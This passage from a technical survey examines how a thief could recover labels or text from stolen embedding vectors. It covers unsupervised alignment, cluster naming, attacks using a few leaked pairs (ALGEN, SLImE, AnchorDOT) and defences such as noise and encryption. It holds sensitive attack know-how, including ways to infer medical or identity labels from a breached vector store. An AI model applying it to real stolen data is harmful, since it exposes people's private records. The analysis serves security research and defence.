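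The experiments fit the case of a thief who takes a large, mixed store with a small sensitive part, such as a company's document archive that includes personnel files. The general documents would supply the training vectors. If the store held only medical notes, the thief would have to train on the stolen medical vectors. Neither method rules this out, since the losses and the cluster matching need no labels or known texts, but neither Jha and colleagues nor Dar tried it on a specialised store.

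One obstacle is the number of vectors. Jha and colleagues varied the number of victim vectors used for training while keeping a million on the attacker's side:

| Victim vectors (GTE) | Counterparts found in GTR's space | Average rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 81% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 92% | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.7 |

The 8,192 patient records in the label test would therefore have been too few to train vec2vec. A large hospital could easily have 50,000 notes, though, and *mini-vec2vec* worked with about 26,000 vectors from each encoder.

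A mismatch between the store's contents and the thief's own texts is a more serious obstacle. In all these tests, both sides' training texts came from the same collection, and Dar's statement of the problem assumes this. A thief who suspects that the vectors represent medical notes can embed published medical articles for comparison, but articles and ward notes differ in style and in how often they mention each disease. With vec2vec, a discriminator could then separate translated notes from real articles even if the translation were perfect, and training would distort the translation until the notes looked like articles. Chen and colleagues similarly note that when two databases share only some of their documents, the unshared documents change the overall shape of each cloud of vectors, which makes any single map between the clouds unreliable.

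Training on the stolen vectors might also help. The translators that Jha and colleagues used were trained on almost no medical language, and training on medical notes would fit the map to the region where it has to be accurate. Someone could use existing data to find out whether that gain would outweigh the mismatch in content, by training vec2vec or *mini-vec2vec* on one hospital's vectors and a reference set from elsewhere.

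*DeepInvert* (2026), a later attack, does learn from the stolen vectors, though it targets language models whose operators scramble the embeddings to hide the text. The attacker collects unlabelled scrambled embeddings from the target and uses them to adapt an inversion model to it. In one test, the top-1 success rate without these embeddings was 0.344, about the same as for InvBert, an attack that doesn't use them. Adding them raised the rate. But *DeepInvert* also relies on supervised training with substitute models, for which the attacker knows both the text and the scrambled embeddings. A thief who knows nothing about the victim's encoder couldn't build such a substitute.

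## When labels can be recovered and when they cannot

An alignment method can align the two sets perfectly and still produce wrong labels, because the stolen vectors may not contain the information needed to distinguish the classes. For the labels to be recoverable, the classes must differ in position or shape, and the labels must match the way the encoder groups its inputs. The stolen and reference sets must also contain similar classes in similar proportions, and their encoders must arrange those classes in similar ways.

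### Interchangeable classes

Suppose that three class centres are each at distance 4 from the other two, in both spaces. Each of the six assignments compares three 4s with three 4s, so all six fit perfectly and the attacker has to pick one at random. Small errors in the stolen distances don't break the tie. If those distances are 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the squared differences add up to 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02 for every assignment. If the reference distances also vary slightly, one assignment will fit best, but only by accident.

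An isosceles triangle is less of a problem. If clusters B and C are 3 apart and A is 5 from both, the attacker can identify A but can't tell B from C. If the attacker guesses at random which is which, all three labels are right half the time and only A's is right the other half, so on average two thirds of the labels are right.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, state the general rule. Let σ be a reshuffling of the clusters that leaves every distance unchanged, so that D₍σ(i)σ(j)₎ = Dᵢⱼ for all i and j. Then for any assignment π,

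cost(π ∘ σ) = cost(π)

because the reshuffling only changes the order in which the same squared differences are added up. An isosceles triangle has two such reshufflings (one of them leaves everything in place), a ring of nine evenly spaced points has 18, and K equidistant classes have K!, which is all of them. More data won't break the tie if the new data have the same symmetry, and neither will a longer search.

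Xu and Kanan tested this with colours. They took 93 sets of embeddings from the layers of 12 vision models, split the numbers in each embedding into two halves, and aligned the halves without using the known matches between them. When the colours were nine evenly spaced hues, 75.3% of the alignments failed catastrophically, which they define as moving at least half of the colours a long way. The rate was 2.2% for nine colours chosen to be asymmetrical and 15.1% for nine drawn at random, so avoiding an exact symmetry isn't enough to make the attack reliable.

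A thief can't choose the classes, but classes from everyday life are seldom as regular as a colour wheel. For 200 ordinary objects in the same study, the search found no relabelling that moved half of them and still fit well. Exact symmetry is more likely when someone designed the classes to be evenly spaced, as with musical tones or directions of movement. Dyer, Azar and colleagues (2017) faced this difficulty in *A cryptography-based approach for movement decoding* when they decoded movements from unlabelled neural recordings by matching distributions. If reaches are equally frequent in every direction, a decoding rotated by any angle fits as well as the right one, so the method needs an asymmetrical set of movements.

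Near-symmetry can be enough to cause errors. Say that B is 5 from A, C is 5 + δ from A, and the distances in the victim's space contain independent random errors e₁ (for AB) and e₂ (for AC), each with standard deviation s. Swapping the names B and C raises the cost by

2δ(δ + e₂ − e₁)

so the wrong assignment wins whenever e₁ − e₂ is larger than δ. With normally distributed errors, this happens 24% of the time if δ equals s, and 1.7% of the time if δ is three times s. Other classes add evidence. If there are ten classes, and B and C differ by s in their distance to each of the other eight, the swap wins only 2.3% of the time. *Minimax rates in permutation estimation for feature matching* (2013) analyses the simpler problem of matching two noisy sets that already share coordinates. There, too, the items must be a minimum distance apart, which depends on the noise, the number of items and the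 dimension, and no method can get round it.

### Training that makes classes equidistant

Training can create this symmetry even when the classes themselves are irregular. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three designs of image classifier on seven datasets and kept training them after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The embeddings of each class moved closer to the class centre, and the centres moved towards equal distances from one another, a pattern the paper calls neural collapse.

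Measured from their common average, the K centres approach the same length r, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(K − 1), which is as far apart as K directions can all be. The squared distance between any two centres is then

2r² + 2r²/(K − 1) = 2r²K/(K − 1)

If an encoder trained on ten classes collapsed fully, each class would be a single point, and every pair of points would be 1.49r apart. A thief could separate the ten classes perfectly but could not tell which was which, because they would have no differences in distance, spread or shape to compare.

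Real encoders rarely collapse fully. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is gradual, beginning before the last phase of training and increasing during it. Papyan and colleagues also measured collapse on the training images, with equal numbers in each class. Stolen embeddings usually come from new inputs, which training did not pull onto the class centres. The encoders in the 2020 digit attack probably stopped well short of collapse, since training ended once they classified 96% of held-out drawings correctly.

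One result from Schnaus and colleagues fits the neural collapse explanation. CINIC-10 takes its pictures from ImageNet, whose labels DeiT learned from. With both language models they compared, DeiT's classes were harder to match on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, whereas the classes of CLIP and DINOv2, which don't learn from class labels, were as easy or easier to match on CINIC-10. But DeiT is only one model, and the study doesn't test the cause.

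When the class centres are equidistant, differences in the classes' spread or shape can still identify the labels. Suppose that three such classes have spreads of 1, 2 and 3 in both spaces. The right assignment matches the spreads exactly, while the wrong assignment with the smallest error swaps two neighbouring values, giving a total squared error of (1 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. *Unsupervised labelling of stolen handwritten digit embeddings with density matching* relies on such differences. Procrustes analysis would fit equidistant centres perfectly under every assignment, so the density score would depend entirely on the spread and shape of each class. Spread and shape can't identify the labels if they have the same symmetry as the centres, as they would if all three classes were round clouds of the same size.

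### Labels that don't follow the clusters

An encoder may group its inputs clearly, but by something other than the label the attacker wants. This matters in vertical federated learning, where organisations that hold different information about the same people train a model together. Each passive party uses a bottom model to turn its data into embeddings. An active party, the only one with the labels, feeds these embeddings into a top model that makes the prediction. A passive party can try to infer the labels from its own embeddings. It owns the encoder, so it doesn't need to align the embeddings, and its success depends on how well they reflect the labels.

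Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested two such attacks. One clusters the embeddings with k-means, and the other fine-tunes the bottom model on a few labelled examples. They then retrained the models with coarser labels that cut across the natural classes, such as whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They report that on handwritten digits the clustering attack's score fell from 85.54% to 17.00%, and the fine-tuning attack's from 93.90% to 18.66%. From these and similar results, they conclude that the attacks' earlier success was largely an illusion.

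The fall on digits comes from the way they rescale the scores. To make tasks with different numbers of classes comparable, they divide the accuracy by the accuracy of guessing and multiply by 10%, the guessing rate for ten digits. Guessing odd or even is right half the time, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. A score of 17.00% therefore means the attack correctly sorted 85% of the digits into odd and even, and 18.66% means 93%. The attacks clearly still worked, though this is less impressive than identifying the exact digit that often.

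The evidence is better for street photographs of house numbers. The clustering attack's score fell from 20.50% to 9.56%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the complete model remained about 90% accurate. However, the attack was already weak, since its original score was only about twice that of guessing.

A clearer demonstration comes from a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues kept the original ten classes and changed the layer that supplies the embeddings. These figures are ordinary accuracies of the clustering attack:

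| Dataset | Embeddings from the second-to-last layer | Embeddings from the fifth-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.72% | 85.54% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72.96% | 20.50% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.31% | 13.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.93% | 18.66% |

The complete models were about equally accurate in both cases. Earlier layers group their inputs less by class, so clusters found there may match the labels poorly.

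The earlier embeddings can still contain information about the label. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this information increases from layer to layer, but it assumes that the label depends on the input only through the network's layers. That is true of the network's own prediction but not of the true label, since no layer can contain more information about the true label than the input does. Later layers instead make the label easier for a simple method to find. On house numbers, the fine-tuning attack got 64.53% right with the same bottom models on which clustering got 20.50%.

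If a thief has no labelled victim vectors, it matters whether the reference set contains classes that the encoder separates. If it does, the thief can also recover coarser labels, because anyone who knows that a drawing is a 7 also knows that it is odd. To recover a property that varies within every cluster, such as which hand the writer used, the thief would need an accurate map of the whole space.

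### Classes in different proportions

One-to-one matching goes wrong when a class is more common in one set than in the other, as in the earlier example of the 7s. Let pₖ be the share of class k in the victim set and qₖ its share in the reference set. If a method has to match everything in one set to something in the other, the share of correct matches can't exceed

Σₖ min(pₖ, qₖ)

Suppose a stolen set of medical notes is 50% diabetes, 30% asthma and 20% fractures, while the attacker's reference set has equal thirds. At most 33.3% + 30% + 20% = 83.3% of the matches can then be correct. At least a sixth must link a stolen diabetes note to a reference note about something else, and these wrong pairs distort the rotation that the attacker calculates from the matches.

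Researchers who adapt classifiers to new data call this problem label shift. The classes look the same as before, but their frequencies have changed. The usual correction estimates the new frequencies from the classifier's own output. Say that a classifier gets 90% of each of two classes right and assigns 58% of the new items to the first class. If p is the true share of that class, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58, which gives p = 60%. The thief can't use this method directly, because the classifier doesn't work on the stolen vectors until they are aligned, and the alignment depends on the proportions. The thief might be able to align the sets, estimate the proportions, resample the reference set to match, and repeat. But a bad first alignment would give bad estimates, and the process could settle on a wrong answer.

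Methods that compare only class centres are less sensitive to class sizes, because the distance between two centres doesn't depend on how many items each class has. The thief still has to find the centres, and k-means tends to split a very large class in two and merge small ones. A class missing from one of the sets is a bigger problem, because a one-to-one assignment must then give at least one cluster a wrong name.

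Unequal proportions can also help the attacker if they are similar in both sets. If three equidistant classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of each set, their sizes identify them. *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases* applied this idea, known as frequency analysis, to encrypted databases (Naveed, Kamara and Wright, 2015). Some encryption schemes always turn the same value into the same ciphertext so that the database can search for it. An attacker who knows from public statistics how common each value is can match ciphertexts to values in order of frequency.

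With clusters of embeddings, the attacker can add the sizes to the score. If cluster i has nᵢ members, the extra term is

Σᵢ nᵢ log q₍π(i)₎

which is highest when the largest cluster gets the name of the most common class, the next largest the second most common, and so on. The score in the 2020 digit attack already includes something similar, because each Gaussian has a weight. The weights couldn't help there, since all the digits were equally common.

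An attacker needs many vectors to tell classes of similar size apart by frequency. If two classes make up 12% and 10% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 items puts them in the wrong order about 9% of the time, but a sample of 10,000 practically never does. However many vectors there are, the attacker still has to trust that the reference proportions match those of the stolen data. In the records of a hospital that specialises in a rare disease, frequency analysis would label the largest cluster as an illness that is common elsewhere.

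### Encoders that organise data differently

A thief who knows the victim's architecture, as Thebaud and colleagues assume, can use a network that has the same tendencies and produces vectors of the same length. It's impossible to tell how much this contributed to the success with digits, because the two encoders had so much else in common.

Jha and colleagues dropped this assumption, though vec2vec preserved medical labels less well when the backbones differed. That result may overstate how much knowing the design helps, because encoders with the same backbone also start from the same pretrained weights. Someone who trains a network of the right design from scratch doesn't get that advantage.

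The way the encoder was trained may matter more than its design. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analysed a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and rebuilds them using only linear steps. The second half of the network can undo any reversible stretching by the first half, so two training runs may rebuild the inputs equally well but assign different distances between them. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this difference, but more training data doesn't. In a second simplified model, two encoders with different training objectives came to rank pairs of inputs by distance in the same order, though the distances still differed. Several of these predictions failed on real networks that don't meet the theorems' conditions, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

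To name clusters, it is enough for the distances between class centres to have the same order in both sets, even if the distances themselves differ. As in the three-class example, the ranking of assignments depends only on the sum of the products DD′. This sum is largest when the longest distance in one set is multiplied by the longest in the other, the second longest by the second longest, and so on. If the victim's encoder distorts the distances but keeps their order, the correct assignment pairs them in this way, so no other assignment can have a larger sum. A rotation can't match the distorted distances, because it leaves every distance unchanged. This is a reason to expect cluster naming to work for some pairs of encoders that a rotation can't align.

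### Are encoders becoming more alike?

A thief who knows nothing about the victim's encoder has to rely on different encoders representing data in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in training objective, data and type of input. For 1,024 captioned images, they compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and found that the overlap grew with the models' capability. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which encoders with the same objective and type of data become so similar that a program can learn to translate between them without paired examples. If that is right, label recovery should get easier as encoders improve.

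Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures can indicate similarity where none exists. For unrelated embeddings, the expected CKA grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples, so large models score higher than small ones by chance. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

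Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times, recalculating the score each time (including the choice of the best layers), and counting only the part of the real score that exceeded the shuffled scores. After this correction, CKA and other measures of overall geometry largely stopped growing with model size. The overlap between neighbours still grew, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

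Shi and colleagues think that the correction may have removed a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute such reversals to choosing the best layers, because the score this produces by chance varies between models. When they compared a fixed layer instead, the correction did not reverse the trend, so they consider the question of overall convergence open.

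*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between an item's neighbours in vision and language models collapses on larger collections, and concluded that the models share only a coarse structure. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test depends on finer distinctions. The overlap stays roughly stable when the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection.

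*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes shared structure from shared distances. It measures the structure of the whole space with minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, and finds that larger models' trees overlap more. Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links that two models' trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence about the wider structure.

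A thief can't reliably name clusters from shared neighbours alone. If cats and dogs are each other's closest classes, the thief can't tell from this which cluster is which. They also need to know how the two classes relate to the others, so they depend on the wider structure that is in dispute. A coarse version of that structure may be enough, because class centres leave out the details of single items. The thief also has to align only one pair of encoders, and two text encoders can be similar enough today even if the general hypothesis that similarity grows with model size turns out to be wrong.

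Alignment can fail even when the same encoder produced both sets of embeddings. Shi and colleagues cite a test of GeoWarP in which one speech encoder processed recordings of two people reading the same sentences. Leaving the vectors unchanged would have matched every sentence, but GeoWarP didn't find that map from the shapes of the two sets alone. Under the map it did find, 26.5% of the candidates were closer than the correct one, compared with about 50% for a random map.

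### Checking the answer without the labels

An attacker who has found a best assignment can first check how far it leads the next one, but a larger lead does not guarantee that the assignment is right. In the digit attack, the leading assignment before fine-tuning was wrong, yet it was ahead of the right one by 0.155 in average log density, more than the right assignment's final lead.

Treating the gap as a probability makes this worse. The sets held at least 3,450 vectors, so a lead of 0.155 per vector adds up to more than 500, which would put the odds in favour of the wrong assignment at over e⁵⁰⁰ to 1. The calculation assumes that the rotation and the Gaussian mixture describe the data exactly, and it counts the same error thousands of times. An attacker could judge the gap better by running practice attacks on their own encoders, which would show how large it usually is when the assignment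 is right and when it is wrong.

A small gap isn't always a bad sign either. Xu and Kanan compared a set of nine evenly spaced hues with a set of 93 colours. On their scale, the smallest mismatch from a wrong relabelling was 0.0794 for the nine hues and only 0.0025 for the 93 colours, but the errors with the smallest mismatches in the larger set only swapped colours that were almost identical. A relabelling that moved half of the 93 colours a long way produced a mismatch of at least 0.33, while a similar relabelling of the nine hues could produce none.

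What the attacker can learn depends on which clusters the leading assignments label differently. If two assignments swap "asthma" and "bronchitis", the attacker can still conclude that both clusters concern the lungs.

Rerunning the search from different starting points helps to distinguish a poor search from a real ambiguity. When Xu and Kanan raised the number of starts from 5 to 320, the share of perfect matches rose from 62% to 100% for people's actual judgements of the nine hues, which are less regular than the colour wheel. For a perfectly regular ring, the average error barely changed, and the search kept returning different answers that fit equally well. A thief who sees such ties knows that more computing won't help. Finding no ties doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, since Schnaus and colleagues had cases in which the best-fitting assignment was mostly wrong.

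The attacker also has to allow for having chosen the best of many possible labellings. Ten classes can be labelled in about 3.6 million ways. Even if the two sets had nothing in common, the best of that many scores would lie about five standard deviations above the average, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed, which is only roughly true. Gröger and colleagues deal with the same problem by repeating the selection on shuffled pairs. The attacker has no pairs to shuffle, but could repeat the search with unrelated reference sets, such as sets of ten letters in place of the ten digits. If the digits fit no better than most sets of letters, the labels are probably worthless. If they fit much better, the hidden items probably are digits, although the labels of two digits could still be swapped.

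Sometimes the stolen data provide a way to check the labels without relying on geometry. If the vectors represent the digits of handwritten dates in a known order, the right labels must produce months from 01 to 12 and days no higher than 31. Swapping the 1s and the 7s would turn October into month 70, and a few dozen dates would be enough to expose the mistake.

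## What a few known pairs or labels would add

A thief may know what a few of the stolen vectors represent. For example, a thief who is also a customer of the bank could find the vectors for the ten digits they drew at registration if the stolen records carry account numbers. They would then have one labelled victim vector per class. If every class forms a clean cluster, they can label all the other vectors without a reference set or second encoder. They find the cluster that contains the known 7, label the whole cluster 7, and do the same for the other digits.

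Known labels also identify classes that can't be identified from geometry alone, such as those that training has placed at equal distances from one another. The same training separates the clusters unusually cleanly, so one labelled vector per class is enough to name them.

One label per class is less reliable if the clusters overlap. If 85% of each class lies in the right cluster, ten randomly chosen labelled vectors, one per class, will all lie in the right clusters only 20% of the time. With five per class, the attacker can match each class to the cluster that holds most of its labelled vectors, and all ten matches are right 76% of the time.

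### One label per class in split learning

Researchers have tested this kind of attack on split learning, in which one party computes embeddings with the first layers of a neural network and another turns them into predictions. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to infer labels from the embeddings alone. The attacker can copy the label of the nearest labelled embedding, cluster the embeddings first, or pass them through a pretrained network that separates the classes better.

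In *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, Liu and Lyu (2022) tested the clustering version with one labelled example per class. They started k-means with the labelled examples as centres and gave each final cluster the label of the known example inside it. The unlabelled vectors pull each centre towards the average of its class, so an unusual example does less harm than it would if the attacker copied the label of the nearest known example.

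The table shows four of their six image collections. The last column gives the accuracy of the complete network on new images.

| Collection | Classes | Attack on training images | Attack on new images | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 89.1% | 88.9% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 62.1% | 64.5% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.7% | 72.3% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81.4% | 26.0% | 50% |

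On CIFAR-10, an attacker with ten labels, one per class, was nearly as accurate as the complete network. On Fashion-MNIST the attack was much less accurate than the network, probably because k-means split or merged some classes, and one label per class can't correct that.

The attacker in this study runs the encoder, but the clustering uses only the vectors and the known labels, so a thief with both could do it without the encoder. The embeddings came from the last layer before the output, where classes are easiest to separate. Liu and Lyu found that accuracy fell with embeddings from earlier layers, as in the federated learning study. They also recovered every training label from the gradients, the corrections the parties exchange during training, but a store of embeddings doesn't contain these.

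### A linear map from leaked pairs

An attacker who knows the full text behind a stolen vector can embed it with their own encoder, which gives them a paired example. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, used such pairs to reconstruct other texts from their embeddings. Write the leaked victim vectors as the rows of a matrix U and the attacker's vectors for the same texts as the rows of V. ALGEN chooses the map W that minimises Σᵢ ‖uᵢW − vᵢ‖², which is

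W = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀV

Unlike the rotation from Procrustes analysis, W can stretch the space and map between vectors of different lengths. A decoder that the attacker has trained on 150,000 public texts then turns the mapped vectors into text.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva scored the reconstructions with Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, from 0 to 100. Random vectors scored 7.09. The attack scored about 10 with one leaked pair, over 20 with 30 pairs, and between 38 and 46 with 1,000, depending on the victim's encoder. Using more than about 2,000 pairs helped little. The decoder scored only 54.16 even on the attacker's own embeddings, so it caused much of the remaining error.

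They call the result with a single pair a partially successful attack, but the formula suggests otherwise. With fewer pairs than dimensions, UᵀU has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the smallest map that fits. For one pair (u, v), this is W = uᵀv/‖u‖², so a stolen vector x becomes

xW = (x·u/‖u‖²) v

Every stolen vector therefore lands on the line through v. The vectors differ only in one number, which reflects how similar each text is to the leaked one. A classifier that compares directions would give the same label to every text on the same side of zero. The small gain over random vectors probably comes from words that many texts share.

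With 1,000 pairs, the reconstructions often had the right subject but the wrong details. From the embedding of a text about flights from Hermosillo in Mexico, ALGEN produced a text about flights from Las Vegas, which it still placed in Mexico. That would be enough to label the text as travel. But the researchers scored only the reconstructed words and names, so the accuracy of class labels is unknown.

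### The defences tried against ALGEN

Chen, Xu and Bjerva also tested four ways of altering the embeddings before an attacker gets them. WET, a watermarking method, applies a linear transformation to every vector, and shuffling reorders the numbers in each one. The other two add random noise, either ordinary Gaussian noise or noise calibrated for local differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about its input. With the latter, a smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise.

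A defence has to leave the embeddings useful, so they also trained classifiers on the altered vectors to tell positive sentences from negative ones. These are their results for the T5 encoder:

| Defence | Rouge-L of the attack | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.06 | 89.5% |
| WET | 24.52 | 87.0% |
| Shuffling | 20.34 | 89.0% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.01 | 22.06 | 88.0% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.05 | 12.11 | 87.5% |
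| Gaussian noise, level 0.1 | 9.57 | 79.0% |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 12 | 6.78 | 89.5% |
| Random vectors | 6.57 | 56.5% |

WET and shuffling offer little protection because the leaked vectors have undergone the same change, and the map W that the attacker fits to them largely undoes it.

At ε = 12, local differential privacy reduced this attack to the level of chance without lowering the classifier's accuracy. The researchers nevertheless conclude that none of the defences works, and they count this one as a failure because the attack kept more than a quarter of its original score. Random vectors, which contain nothing about the text, also keep 26% of that score. An attacker with more pairs might still do better, since averaging over them reduces the effect of the noise.

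The last column matters more for label recovery. A classifier still identified the sentiment of 89.5% of the sentences from the protected vectors, so the noise hid the wording but left the sentiment recoverable. That classifier learned from 59,560 labelled sentences, far more than a thief is likely to have, so the test doesn't show how well a thief with a handful of labels would do.

### Tags from image embeddings

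*Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same linear map to photographs. Its method, SLImE, maps a victim's image vector into the attacker's space, where a program trained on public captioned photographs ranks short tags such as "wooden table" by how well they fit. A language model can then turn the best tags into a caption. The researchers attacked four image encoders, including commercial ones from Google and Cohere, using between one and 10,000 pairs.

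Exact tags were hard to recover. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose with the number of pairs but stayed below 0.25 even with 10,000. When the researchers also accepted any of the 50 tags most similar to a correct one, F1 reached about 0.8. For the 0.8 figure, the correct tags were those the program retrieved from the attacker's own embedding of the photograph. Scores were substantially lower when the correct tags came from human captions.

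For one photograph of a kitchen, the method retrieved "kitchen table", "open kitchen" and "counter space", which is enough to tell an attacker the type of room. It missed the black chairs, metal shelves and track lighting that people had mentioned.

The captions scored over 20 on Rouge-L with a single pair, which the researchers present as evidence that one leaked item is enough. The objection to ALGEN's single-pair result applies here too, because SLImE ranks tags by direction and so, with one pair, gives practically every photograph the same list. A fair test would compare these captions with one stock caption used for every photograph.

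### Combining a few pairs with many unpaired vectors

ALGEN and SLImE fit their maps to the pairs alone and ignore the rest of the stolen set. AnchorDOT, the method Kordes and Dorent (2026) present in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, uses both pairs and unpaired embeddings. It is meant for connecting image or molecule encoders with text encoders when pairs are scarce, and the paper doesn't discuss attacks.

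AnchorDOT first describes every vector by its similarities to the N known pairs, much as Moschella and colleagues did with anchor words. It corrects for anchors that point in nearly the same direction, which would otherwise count several times. If φ(uᵢ) and φ(vⱼ) are the descriptions of two items, one from each space, the cost of matching them is

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(φ(uᵢ), φ(vⱼ))

Each match now has a cost of its own, so a few pairs turn the quadratic assignment problem into an ordinary one.

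The second step finds a table T of fractional matches that minimises

Σᵢⱼ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − εH(T)

The entropy H(T) is larger when the weight is spread more evenly, so an ambiguous item can match several others. ε sets the strength of this effect and is unrelated to privacy here. Every item must send out or receive a fixed share of the total weight, which stops a few hubs from attracting most of the matches. In a test on the same costs, the right item was among the top ten 80% of the time with this rule, compared with 64% to 67% for nearest-neighbour matching. AnchorDOT also trains two small networks to reproduce the matches, so it can place new vectors without solving the problem again.

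Kordes and Dorent compared it with five other methods, all given the same 500 pairs. The first three in the table use only the pairs, while the others also use unpaired data. Each method had to find the right caption among 400 for photographs from Flickr30k.

| Method | Unpaired data | Right caption first | Right caption in top ten | Right molecule description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | No | 0.90% | 5.60% | 0.20% |
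| ASIF | No | 10.35% | 42.45% | 8.40% |
| Same networks, pairs only | No | 22.05% | 60.45% | 16.10% |
| SUE | Yes | 7.80% | 37.50% | 3.25% |
| SOTAlign | Yes | 35.60% | 76.20% | 20.30% |
| AnchorDOT | Yes | 36.55% | 79.25% | 22.10% |

AnchorDOT's lead over SOTAlign is small, and on a second collection of photographs SOTAlign ranked the right caption first slightly more often. The gain from adding unpaired data is clearer, since the same networks did much worse when trained on the pairs alone. The unpaired photographs and captions didn't have to match, so a thief's reference set wouldn't need to contain any of the stolen items.

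The researchers also used the aligned spaces to classify 700 new photographs into seven categories, such as cat, mountain and snow. After training on Flickr30k, AnchorDOT classified 89.9% correctly, compared with 87.5% for SOTAlign and 72.3% for SUE. Random guessing would get 14% right. None of the methods had seen labelled examples of the categories, so 500 captioned photographs were enough to recover broad labels.

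Leaked pairs may be less useful if they come from different material. After training on another collection, AnchorDOT ranked the right Flickr30k caption in the top ten 59.7% of the time, down from 79.3%.

### None, a few or many

Kordes and Dorent also tested alignment without pairs on the same task. Gromov–Wasserstein matching and Wasserstein Procrustes performed close to chance, which is 2.5% for the top ten. AnchorDOT reached 79% with 500 pairs and about 90% with 8,000, by which point the unpaired data no longer helped. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from the first 500 pairs.

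They go too far in inferring that independently trained image and text encoders share too little structure to align without pairs. They didn't test GeoWarP, which roughly aligned such encoders without any. At its average score on MS COCO, about 62 of 400 captions would be closer to an image than the right caption. A better method would narrow the gap between having no pairs and having a few, but probably wouldn't close it.

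For more similar encoders, the gap between aligning with and without known pairs can almost disappear, as it did when Thebaud and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and when *mini-vec2vec* aligned text encoders. So known pairs help the attacker most when the two encoders differ greatly.

The other studies can't refine this estimate because ALGEN's scores measure shared words, SLImE's measure tags and captions, and Liu and Lyu measured labels in a single space that needed no alignment. What counts as "a few" also varies between studies. ALGEN gained more between 30 and 1,000 pairs than between none and 30, whereas Kordes and Dorent's main comparison starts at 500.

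Even when known pairs wouldn't improve the map, an attacker could use them to check it. A random assignment of ten classes has a 1 in 30,240 chance of getting five particular classes right, so five known labels from different classes would expose almost any failed alignment, though they could miss a swap between two of the other classes. With vec2vec, two or three known texts would be enough to tell a successful run from a failed one.

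## Defences and what each one stops

To recover labels, a thief must be able to read the stolen vectors, align them with a reference set and tell the classes apart. A defender can target any of these steps. Researchers designed most existing defences to stop attackers from rebuilding the original text, voice or face, and a defence that does this well can still let a thief learn that a record concerns diabetes.

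### Leaving less to steal

The simplest measures limit what a thief can take. Requiring a login would have kept casual visitors out of the open Chroma databases that UpGuard found. The owner can also store the table that links vectors to people in a separate system. Without that table, a thief who is also a customer can't look up their own digits and use them as known labels, and a recovered label does less harm if the thief doesn't know whose record it is.

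Storing fewer vectors also helps, at least for text, since vec2vec failed with 10,000 stolen vectors. But the 2020 digit attack needed fewer than 5,000, so a small store with few, distinct classes isn't safe.

Deleting a record may not remove its vector. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into a Chroma database and deleted 500 of them normally. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the index file still held all 500 vectors, practically unchanged. Such databases link each vector to its neighbours in a graph. Removing a vector would mean repairing those links, so the software only marks it as deleted.

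The researchers also tested whether deleted vectors reveal labels. They embedded 4,324 photographs of 158 people, deleted some of the vectors, and trained a classifier on the rest. It named the right person for 99.17% of the deleted vectors. The experiment did not test alignment, because the classifier had labelled vectors from the same encoder, but it does show that deletion left the vectors as informative as before. Rebuilding the index removes the deleted vectors from it, but not from backups or earlier copies.

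### Encrypting the store

Ordinary encryption, such as the AES standard, turns a vector into bytes that look random. The encrypted versions of two 7s are no more alike than those of a 7 and a 4, so a thief without the key has nothing to cluster or align. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted vectors in only about 0.005 milliseconds each. They propose encrypting a user's vectors when the user asks for deletion and then destroying the key. In their test, searches found 90.4% of the correct neighbours while the encrypted vectors remained in the graph. The vectors stay recoverable until the key is gone, and SQLite, a common database program, can leave deleted keys readable in the free space of its file.

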